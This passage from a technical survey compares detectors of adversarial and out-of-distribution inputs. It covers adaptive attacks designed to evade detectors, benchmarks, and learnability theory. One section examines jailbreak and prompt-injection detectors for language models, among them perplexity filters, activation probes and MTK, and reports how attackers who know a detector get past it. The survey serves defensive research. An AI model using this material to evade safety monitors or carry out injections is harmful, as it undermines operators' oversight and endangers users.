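The analysis includes no attacks. It also uses the resized LSUN pictures that *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes, so artifacts may affect some of the rankings. It still suggests that engineers should test a detector on the network they plan to use, testing each stage separately if the detector has two.

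### An attacker who knows the detector

An adaptive attack has to change the classifier's answer and pass the detector at the same time. If S is the detector's score, τ its threshold and t the label the attacker wants, a natural objective is to maximise

log p_t(x + δ) − λ · max(0, τ − S(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second term is zero once the input passes, so the optimization does not push the input to look more normal than necessary. If the threshold is 0.80, a score of 0.65 adds a penalty of 0.15λ, while any score above 0.80 adds none. A two-stage detector needs one such term for each stage. The tester should try several values of λ and several random starts, and count an input as a failure of the system if any attempt succeeds.

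A detector that labels inputs as ordinary, adversarial or OOD gives an attacker more possible goals. One attacker may want an altered stop sign to pass as ordinary, while another may only need the detector to call it OOD, because the car then ignores the sign and reports no attack. A test therefore needs a separate attack for each type of error in the confusion matrix.

A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Several signs of this have come up in earlier sections:

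- A larger budget produces fewer errors, as in the test of UNICAD.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails often, as with one of the detectors that Sehwag and colleagues tested.
- An attack that takes the defence into account does worse than one that ignores it, as with ROSS.
- Many restarts find far more errors than the best single run, which suggests that still more restarts would find others.

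Some attacks target more than a single detector score. Karunanayake and colleagues describe an attack by Kaya and colleagues that makes attacked images statistically similar to ordinary ones at every layer at once, because an image that looks normal at one layer may stand out at another. It evaded four detectors of adversarial examples, two detectors of dataset shift and an OOD detector. It would be a good test for an image version of Chiang and Lee's two-stage detector, which relies on differences between layers.

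The survey also points out that an attacker who starts with an OOD input has no reason to keep the change small. For example, an altered poster doesn't have to resemble the original, as long as people still see that it is not a stop sign. Yoon and colleagues therefore searched for difficult OOD pictures by rotating, recolouring and combining existing ones with a generative model. These pictures lowered ATOM's AUROC to 0.69. A test limited to small perturbations would miss them.

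Certified methods allow a more precise estimate of a detector's worst-case AUROC. The AUROC under the best known attack is an upper limit, and the guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit. For GOOD on CIFAR-10, the survey lists an upper limit of 0.686 and a lower limit of 0.678, so a stronger attack within the same budget could reduce the AUROC by at most 0.008.

### What existing benchmarks measure

OpenOOD is the main benchmark for clean OOD inputs. Its project page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has leaderboards for six image benchmarks, two of them full-spectrum, but none for adversarial attacks. The latest release of *OpenOOD* as of June 2026 was version 1.5, from June 2023, although contributors had added newer detectors to the code. Its near-OOD data for ImageNet include the carefully checked NINCO but also SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues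 found known classes in 42% of pictures.

RobustBench, a benchmark for adversarial examples, ranks classifiers by how many attacked images they still label correctly. It generates the attacks mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It doesn't test whether a network can reject unknown classes or detect an attack.

In 2024, Karunanayake and colleagues found no standard evaluation for robust OOD detection. The studies they reviewed used L∞ budgets ranging from 0.001 to 8/255, a factor of about 31. Their summary lists an AUROC of 0.927 for ALOE and 0.693 for ATD, but these scores aren't directly comparable because ALOE was tested with a budget of 1/255 and ATD with 8/255. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues later tested both methods at 8/255, ATD did better.

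Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) came closest to a joint benchmark in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They added images attacked with fixed settings to OpenOOD and tested 16 detectors that work on already trained networks. They rated only two as even partly robust to attacks. The attacks target the classifier, and the detector is supposed to flag the resulting images, so the benchmark tests joint detection but not whether a detector can tell an attack from a new class.

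Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing every new OOD detector on standard adversarial examples. They put adaptive attacks last on their roadmap and do not consider resistance to them the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector that only has to notice new classes, but a detector meant to report attacks has to work against attackers who try to evade it.

Other benchmarks use the term "OOD" differently. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests object detectors against adversarial attacks and OOD inputs, but its OOD inputs are corrupted images of known classes. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that for models trained on huge collections of images and captions, it is hard even to say in advance which classes are known and which are unknown.

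Researchers still often put together their own tests. In 2026, for example, Stoica and colleagues took their datasets from OpenOOD and added their own attacks in both directions. No public benchmark appears to include all four cells and score a three-way answer.

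## Does the distinction hold for large language and vision-language models?

The definitions in the earlier sections assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a known training set and an attacker who makes small changes. Vision-language models don't need the fixed list, and large language models usually violate all three assumptions. The distinction between unfamiliar and crafted inputs still makes sense for both, but for language models it depends on what a text is meant to do, which is harder to measure than its distance from the training data.

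### What counts as unfamiliar or crafted

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of short texts, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and choosing the closest text. The user writes the list of texts. If the list contains only the three road signs, a picture of a cow is out-of-distribution (OOD). Adding "a photo of a cow" to the list makes the same picture in-distribution without changing the model.

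A chatbot has no list of classes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the training data of large language models cover almost the whole internet, that similar or identical content can appear in many places, and that developers rarely publish the data. A held-out test set from the same distribution therefore hardly exists any more. Researchers instead choose a collection of ordinary prompts and measure how far a new prompt is from it. A question in Khmer may then count as OOD even if the model can answer it well.

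Adversarial examples are similarly hard to define for language models. For images, the perturbation budget ensures that an attacked stop sign is still a stop sign. But as Rando and colleagues note, a language model should never produce harmful content, whatever the input, so there is no original to stay close to and no natural budget. Most crafted text is either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse to produce. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email.

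The appropriate responses also differ for language models. A car should abstain when it sees an unknown sign, but a chatbot should usually answer an unusual, harmless question, and it should refuse a jailbreak that asks for something harmful. Prompt injection is the closest match to the attacked stop sign, because the model should still carry out the user's original request and ignore the attacker's text. A joint detector that blocks everything unfamiliar would mostly hurt people who write in rare languages or formats.

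### Response profiles of attacked pictures

Small perturbations are still the usual attack on vision-language models, so detectors from image classification carry over fairly easily. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each picture with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. The detector summarises the 70 similarities, called the picture's response profile, in 43 numbers. Most of these describe how strongly the picture matches each category. Others measure how far the scores for the strongest categories are from their usual values, and how much the similarities change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

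A further group measures whether related prompts respond alike. The detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and computes

E = Σ A_ij · (s_i − s_j)²

over all linked pairs, where s_i is the picture's similarity to prompt i and A_ij is the strength of the link. Suppose the prompts for "dog" and "puppy" have a link of strength 1. Similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 add 0.0001 to the sum. If an attack lowers the second to 0.18, the pair adds 0.01, a hundred times as much.

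A small network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, turns the 43 numbers into a score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on three CLIP-style models, three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet) and five attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and an attack that warps the picture instead of changing its colours. The AUROC was between 0.91 and nearly 1.00 in all 45 combinations. When trained only on PGD, the network still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the other four attacks, which is good evidence that it learned more than the traces of one algorithm.

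The maximum softmax probability was much less consistent, with AUROCs from 0.58 to nearly 1.00, although it beat the response profile in six of the 15 combinations on Tiny ImageNet. The most useful addition to the category measurements was stability under small changes, as one might expect from Kalita and Singh's results. With 5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures flagged, the category measurements alone caught 74% of PGD examples. Adding stability raised this to 88%, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 93%. But measuring stability slows the detector, because the model has to process four versions of each picture. This takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for confidence alone.

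### Comparison with GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* scores the picture's embedding directly, using four measures from earlier sections: nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It argues theoretically that if clean embeddings lie within a distance α of a surface and attacked ones lie more than 3α away from it, attacked embeddings are on average further from a random clean embedding than other clean embeddings are. The detector therefore treats a large distance as a sign of an attack.

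This works about as well as the response profile against ordinary attacks. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC above 0.99 on all five classification datasets for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50. It did much worse on ALBEF, a model that combines image and text in a shared encoder, when the attack targeted the combined representation. Its AUROC on ImageNet was then only 0.52, and the best of the four scores, Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.81.

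Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks designed to evade each detector. The table shows the mean AUROC over three such attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |

The response profile does best, but it still does worse than when the attacker ignored the detector. Its AUROC against the same three kinds of attack was then at least 0.98. The ranking also depends on the attacks being equally strong against all five detectors, which is hard to ensure.

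GeoDetect's adaptive tests used image retrieval, where the model matches pictures with captions. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 for one CLIP model and from 0.998 to 0.51 for ALBEF. LID held up better on another dataset, COCO, but on Flickr30k its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.32 for the same CLIP model, well below chance. The paper calls the method robust under adaptive attack, which overstates these results.

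Neither study reports results on OOD pictures, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave real-world distribution shifts to future work. GeoDetect would probably flag an unfamiliar object as an attack, because both can be far from the reference pictures. The result for the response profile is harder to predict. Its reference statistics for CIFAR-10 come only from animals and vehicles, so a plate of food should have an unusual profile, but the network wasn't trained to tell whether that kind of unusual profile indicates an attack.

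The GeoDetect experiments include the reverse test, in which an OOD score has to detect attacks. The score, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names. On the CLIP model with a ResNet-50, its AUROC for detecting one attack ranged from 0.96 on STL-10 to 0.41 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance.

### Perplexity

The simplest detector for language models is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

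perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 4. Replacing the third token with one whose probability is 0.0001 raises it to about 22.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that rejects prompts above a perplexity threshold. The filter suited the attacks of the time because automatic searches tended to produce gibberish. However, averaging over a long prompt can hide a short adversarial string, so the study also tested a version that scores the text in separate windows. If the first 90 tokens of a prompt have an average negative log-probability of 3 and the last ten have an average of 10, the average for the whole prompt is only 3.7, but a window covering the last ten tokens scores 10.

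Perplexity does not show why a text is unexpected. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the language model GPT-2, and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045 without changing its meaning. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity and cause false alarms. In its tests, a perplexity filter worked very well on attacks that people cannot read but poorly on those written in normal language.

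Perplexity is, in effect, an OOD score for text. It flags rare harmless text along with machine-optimised strings, and it misses attacks that read like ordinary prose. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) aims to detect these fluent attacks by looking for changes in the model's uncertainty as it processes the prompt.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured both problems on four language models and twelve families of jailbreaks. On three of the models, windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 1.00 for one family that adds an optimised string to the request, but averaged only 0.52 to 0.60 over all twelve families. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it flagged 12% to 17% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

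### Detectors that use the model's activations

Newer detectors use a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. The simplest is a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of these numbers that separates attacks from harmless text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic already runs such probes on the material its AI agents read in many of its products.

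Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe and three other detectors that use a model's internal signals. They first set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, and applied it to ToxicChat. They also set the thresholds on ToxicChat itself. The table shows the results for Llama-2.

| Detector | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
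|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) | 24% | 97% | 57% |
| Linear probe | 20% | 95% | 71% |
| GradSafe | 8% | 78% | 70% |
| HiddenDetect | 8% | 62% | 49% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16% | 34% | 25% |

The harmless ToxicChat prompts are a covariate shift because they are ordinary requests but messier than the ones in Dolly. MTK and the probe respond to this shift partly as they would to an attack. Raising the threshold to stop the false alarms makes them miss many real attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model. All four language models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may differ for current models.

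MTK shows how such a detector can treat unusual prompts as malicious. At each layer, it ranks 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmful, by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. If the three nearest harmless prompts rank first, third and fourth, the average is 2.67. MTK flags a prompt when its sequence of averages across the layers is unlike that of harmless prompts. On three of the four models, attacks with an optimised string had *fewer* harmful prompts ranked ahead of the harmless ones than ordinary prompts did. By that measure the attacks looked especially harmless, so MTK could flag them only because their sequences were unusual.

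*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK and reports that it catches 95% of attacks on Llama-2 while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of "pseudo-malicious" ones, which look harmful but aren't. The retest by Tehabsim and colleagues does not necessarily contradict this, but it shows that the false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are tested.

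A detector can fail this way despite a high AUROC. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the optimised strings but caught 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. This can happen if almost every attack scores higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the rest. Adding similar attacks to the stored prompts raised detection to 100%, but on Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other eleven families from 47% to between 10% and 14%.

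### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Kale and Vishwanath tested more directly whether a probe detects the attack itself. They tested six open models in AgentDojo, a simulator in which AI agents handle tasks such as banking and email. They could detect injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from only the text's length and its position in the conversation, without using the model. A probe can therefore do very well on the usual test by learning when attacks tend to appear.

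To remove these shortcuts, they added matched examples to the training data: the same moment in the conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the same format as the attack. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged. "New" applications were not in the probe's training data.

| Text | Standard probe, seen | Matched examples, seen | Standard probe, new | Matched examples, new |
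|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe flagged almost everything that resembled an instruction. Training with matched examples removed most of these false alarms in familiar applications and barely reduced detection there. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed many more plain-text attacks. The probes also differed in fitting method, but a probe that combined the new method with the old data still flagged 95% of the harmless notices in familiar applications, so the change in data explains most of the improvement.

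Text classifiers that do not use a model's activations can take similar shortcuts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes further training of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for detecting attacks. As the classifier learned to catch attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, it apparently also learned to treat Wikipedia text itself as a sign of an attack. Its false alarm rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%.

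*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same kind of problem across 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

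Some activation-based detectors handle unusual formats well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports no false alarms on code or grade-school mathematics for any of four models, although both typically cause false alarms in perplexity-based detectors. The detector flagged 3% to 6% of Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on a test with hard negatives (harmless inputs that resemble attacks), compared with 0.709 for an ordinary text classifier. But with 5% of harmless inputs flagged, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 48% when the attacker knew about it.

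### Rare languages

The evidence on uncommon languages is much weaker. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat attacks as OOD by definition. Their detector, T3, learns what harmless English prompts look like from about 40,000 examples and flags anything sufficiently different. It had an AUROC of about 0.98 for toxic text in each of 14 languages, which they take as evidence that harmful content looks atypical in any language.

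However, the harmless texts in these tests came from T3's own English reference collection, so a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also separate toxic Japanese from harmless English very well. T3 did about equally well when the toxic text was in English, so it does not rely only on language, but the test cannot show whether it would accept a harmless question in Japanese. Similarly, its AUROC of over 0.99 for code that violates a policy cannot show whether it would accept harmless code.

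Harmful requests are not always atypical, either. T3's two versions had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.68 for the harmful requests in XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether models are too cautious. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of harmless prompts at the threshold where it caught 95% of harmful ones.

A fairer test compares harmful and harmless text in the same language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) did this with activation-based classifiers and harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages. The best classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful prompts caught and harmless prompts accepted) was 0.89 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have relied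 partly on the kind of shortcut Fomin describes. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, models represent the difference less well in languages with fewer resources.

These two studies concern harmful requests in general, whether or not they are crafted attacks. None of the studies described here reports both false alarms on harmless prompts in rare languages and detection of attacks in those languages.

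### No three-way test

The separation between adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs also remains unmeasured for larger models. Chiang and Lee ran their three-way test on small BERT-type classifiers, and none of the studies of larger models described here repeats it. Kale and Vishwanath come closest by reporting harmless look-alikes and attacks side by side, but their probe has only two outputs, so it classifies a harmless text in a strange format as either normal or an injection.

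One way around the problem is to judge prompts by their effects instead of their appearance. The monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) does this, so an unusual prompt that leads to a harmless answer need not raise an alarm. While flagging 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks, since it is not designed to detect failed ones. An operator who wants to know who is attacking the system would still need a detector that recognises crafted prompts.

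## What does theory say can and cannot be achieved?

Most detectors fail against attackers who know about them, and none works on every kind of unfamiliar input. Theory partly explains why. Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked inputs correctly, and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is impossible without assumptions about what those inputs can be. Theory also gives a positive result for systems that receive many test inputs at once and are allowed to decline to answer some of them.

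### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

A robust classifier must correctly label every input altered within a set distance. A robust detector seems to have an easier job, because it may also reject altered inputs, as long as it classifies the clean ones correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

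The classifier first runs the detector on the input x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that point's label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a clean input x and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂.

- The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
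- Any point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x.
- The detector is robust at ε, so any point it accepts within ε of x gets the correct label.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a stop sign at 0 and a speed-limit sign at 10. The detector accepts −1 to 1 as "stop" and 9 to 11 as "speed limit", and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8, because moving either sign by up to 8 cannot put it in the other's range. If an attacker moves the stop sign to 4, the detector rejects it, but a search of the inputs within 4 of it, from 0 to 8, finds only ones accepted as "stop". No classifier could be robust at a distance of 5, because an input of 5 could have come from either sign.

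Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject some clean inputs, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

For a deep network, nobody knows an efficient way to search every picture within ε/2, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers today more than computing power does. For example, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures but does much worse on new ones. If Tramèr is right, a detector that works at 8/255 should surprise us as much as a classifier that works equally well at 4/255. This argument is less certain than the theorem, since an unlimited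 search at test time might help.

### What the reduction implies about published detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The table shows six that appeared in earlier sections. The third column is a lower bound, which Tramèr mostly calculated by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%.

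| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Neighbour counts (Raghuram and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
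| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Either these papers contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or their detectors would fail against stronger attacks. Later attacks did break several of them. However, many of the papers reported results only for fixed attacks, and Tramèr interpreted those results as claims about every possible attack. Raghuram and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed an L2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace one digit with another, so the attacks they used must have been far weaker than the strongest possible.

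Results for certified defences closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one certified detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Patch size, measured as the number of adjacent changed pixels, does not obey it, so the theorem does not cover stickers on road signs.

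### The error that overlap makes unavoidable

A different problem arises in OOD detection, where the training data contain no OOD examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a learner can succeed anyway. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions in some allowed set.

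Suppose a single number again describes each picture. In-distribution pictures are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and OOD pictures from 8 to 18, so 20% of each kind fall between 8 and 10, where nothing distinguishes them. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, accepting this region causes an error rate of 0.2α and rejecting it causes 0.2(1 − α). The lowest possible error rate is therefore

0.2 · min(α, 1 − α)

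The lowest possible error rate is 10% when the two kinds are equally common, and more training data cannot reduce it. The best detector would still have an AUROC of 0.98, because only 4% of pairs have both pictures in the overlap, and it ranks half of those correctly.

The learner also has to decide what to do with the overlap without knowing α.

| Decision for pictures from 8 to 10 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
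|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Reject all | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Accept half | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest possible error | 2% | 10% | 2% |

No single decision is best in every column, and the training data contain no information about α because they are all in-distribution. Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for learning. If R_in and R_out are a detector h's error rates on the two kinds of input, then for every α

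min_h [(1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)] = (1 − α) · min_h R_in(h) + α · min_h R_out(h)

In the example, the right side is zero, because accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero. The left side is 0.2 · min(α, 1 − α), so the condition fails.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the problem remains under AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. This is because the learner also doesn't know which OOD distribution it will face. Suppose the OOD pictures might instead lie between −8 and 2. A detector that treats 8 to 10 as more suspicious than 0 to 2 has an AUROC of 0.98 if the OOD pictures are at the high end, but only 0.94 if they are at the low end. Treating the two regions alike gives 0.96 in both cases. The larger the set of allowed OOD distributions, the more such compromises a detector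 has to make.

### Assumptions that make OOD detection learnable

OOD detection may not be learnable even when in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that if the OOD inputs can be anything outside the in-distribution region, a fully connected network of fixed size can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is little help in practice because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

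Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result. They proved that ruling out overlap is not enough even if the detector can be any function and the amount of training data it needs can vary without limit from case to case. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

It helps if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every in-distribution one, because the detector can then accept exactly the inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer in-distribution ones as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a fixed threshold. If the in-distribution region also has a limited diameter, one can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough. That number could still be enormous for images, because covering a region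 takes many more examples in higher dimensions.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found that learning is possible without a gap if the two distributions do not overlap and at least one has a density that changes smoothly.

Fang and colleagues have another positive result, for training data that can come from only finitely many distributions. OOD detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector is close to the best possible on the in-distribution inputs and on every allowed OOD distribution at once. This may well be true of a benchmark with a few very different test sets, but an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen on the next unfamiliar dataset. Fang and colleagues also warn that near-OOD inputs may overlap with the in-distribution data, in which case detection may not be learnable.

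### Abstaining without knowing the cause

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that does not have to determine where an input came from. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier may have replaced any of the test inputs with anything. The learner then chooses which test inputs to classify and which to reject, aiming to make few errors on those it accepts and to reject few unaltered ones.

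The learner needs the test inputs because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal on its own, but a sudden cluster of them is suspicious.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

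Few errors remain because the search includes the true labelling rule. This rule agrees with h on the training examples, so the search would have continued if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. Rejectron rejects few unaltered inputs because it never rejects a training example, and this mostly carries over to new inputs from the same distribution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong and the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects are both at most

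ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, ε* is 5.9%. With ten times as much data, it falls to 2.0%. In ordinary learning, the corresponding bound would fall nearly tenfold, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can in general improve on the square root here. If d were a million, reaching 5.9% would take about 20 billion training examples and as many test inputs.

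The guarantee does not limit how many of the altered inputs the learner rejects. If the test inputs come from a distribution Q instead of the training distribution P, the share it rejects can be as high as its rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. In the overlap example, that distance is 0.8, so a learner that rejects 6% of inputs from P might reject 86% of inputs from Q.

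But the overlap does little harm. An input at 9 resembles the training data and has the same correct label whichever distribution it came from, so the learner can usually classify it. The error that Fang and colleagues prove unavoidable comes from requiring the learner to identify which distribution the input came from.

### What the guarantee assumes

Rejectron's guarantee requires that the true labelling rule be one of the classifiers the learner can choose, and that it stay the same between training and use. If even the best classifier mislabels a share η of both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Rejectron also needs a program that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset, which nobody has for neural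 networks.

The theory assumes a rule that gives every input one of two labels, so it covers familiar classes in unfamiliar forms better than unknown classes. A cow has a correct label if the question is "Is this a stop sign?", but not if the network has to choose between "stop" and "speed limit". In the second case, Rejectron may accept the cow if all the classifiers that fit the training data agree on a label for it.

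The guarantee also limits the overall error rate, not the attacker's success rate. If 0.5% of the test inputs are attacks and ε* is 5.9%, every attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested URejectron, a simplified version that needs no labels, on eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test, an attacker took one misclassified picture of each letter and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing a single pixel each time. In the other, capital versions of the same letters appeared. URejectron made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals but 77% with the repeated mistakes. However, thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect, and the capitals counted as the same classes as the lower-case letters.

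### Later work on abstention

Results on deep networks are mixed. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tried URejectron on GTSRB, a set of German road-sign photographs. URejectron worked as expected against PGD attacks transferred from another model. But *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes that the approach did poorly against a stronger attack designed for learners that use test inputs.

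Palumbo and colleagues combine access to the test inputs with a rule from Tramèr's paper that rejects anything close to the decision boundary. In theory, adding this rule triples the size of the perturbations that a learner with access to the test inputs can withstand, although their algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 73.9% accuracy with rejection, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier.

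Researchers have also studied how much computation such guarantees take. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that the problem is equivalent to learning while almost completely avoiding one type of error, such as false positives. This is probably harder than ordinary learning but easier than learning with arbitrarily wrong labels.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding whether to reject a whole batch of test inputs is as hard as picking out the bad ones, up to a polynomial factor, if the training distribution can be anything. Both tasks are probably intractable even for classifiers that split the input space with one flat boundary. For these classifiers, both become tractable if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice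 before it sees the test set.

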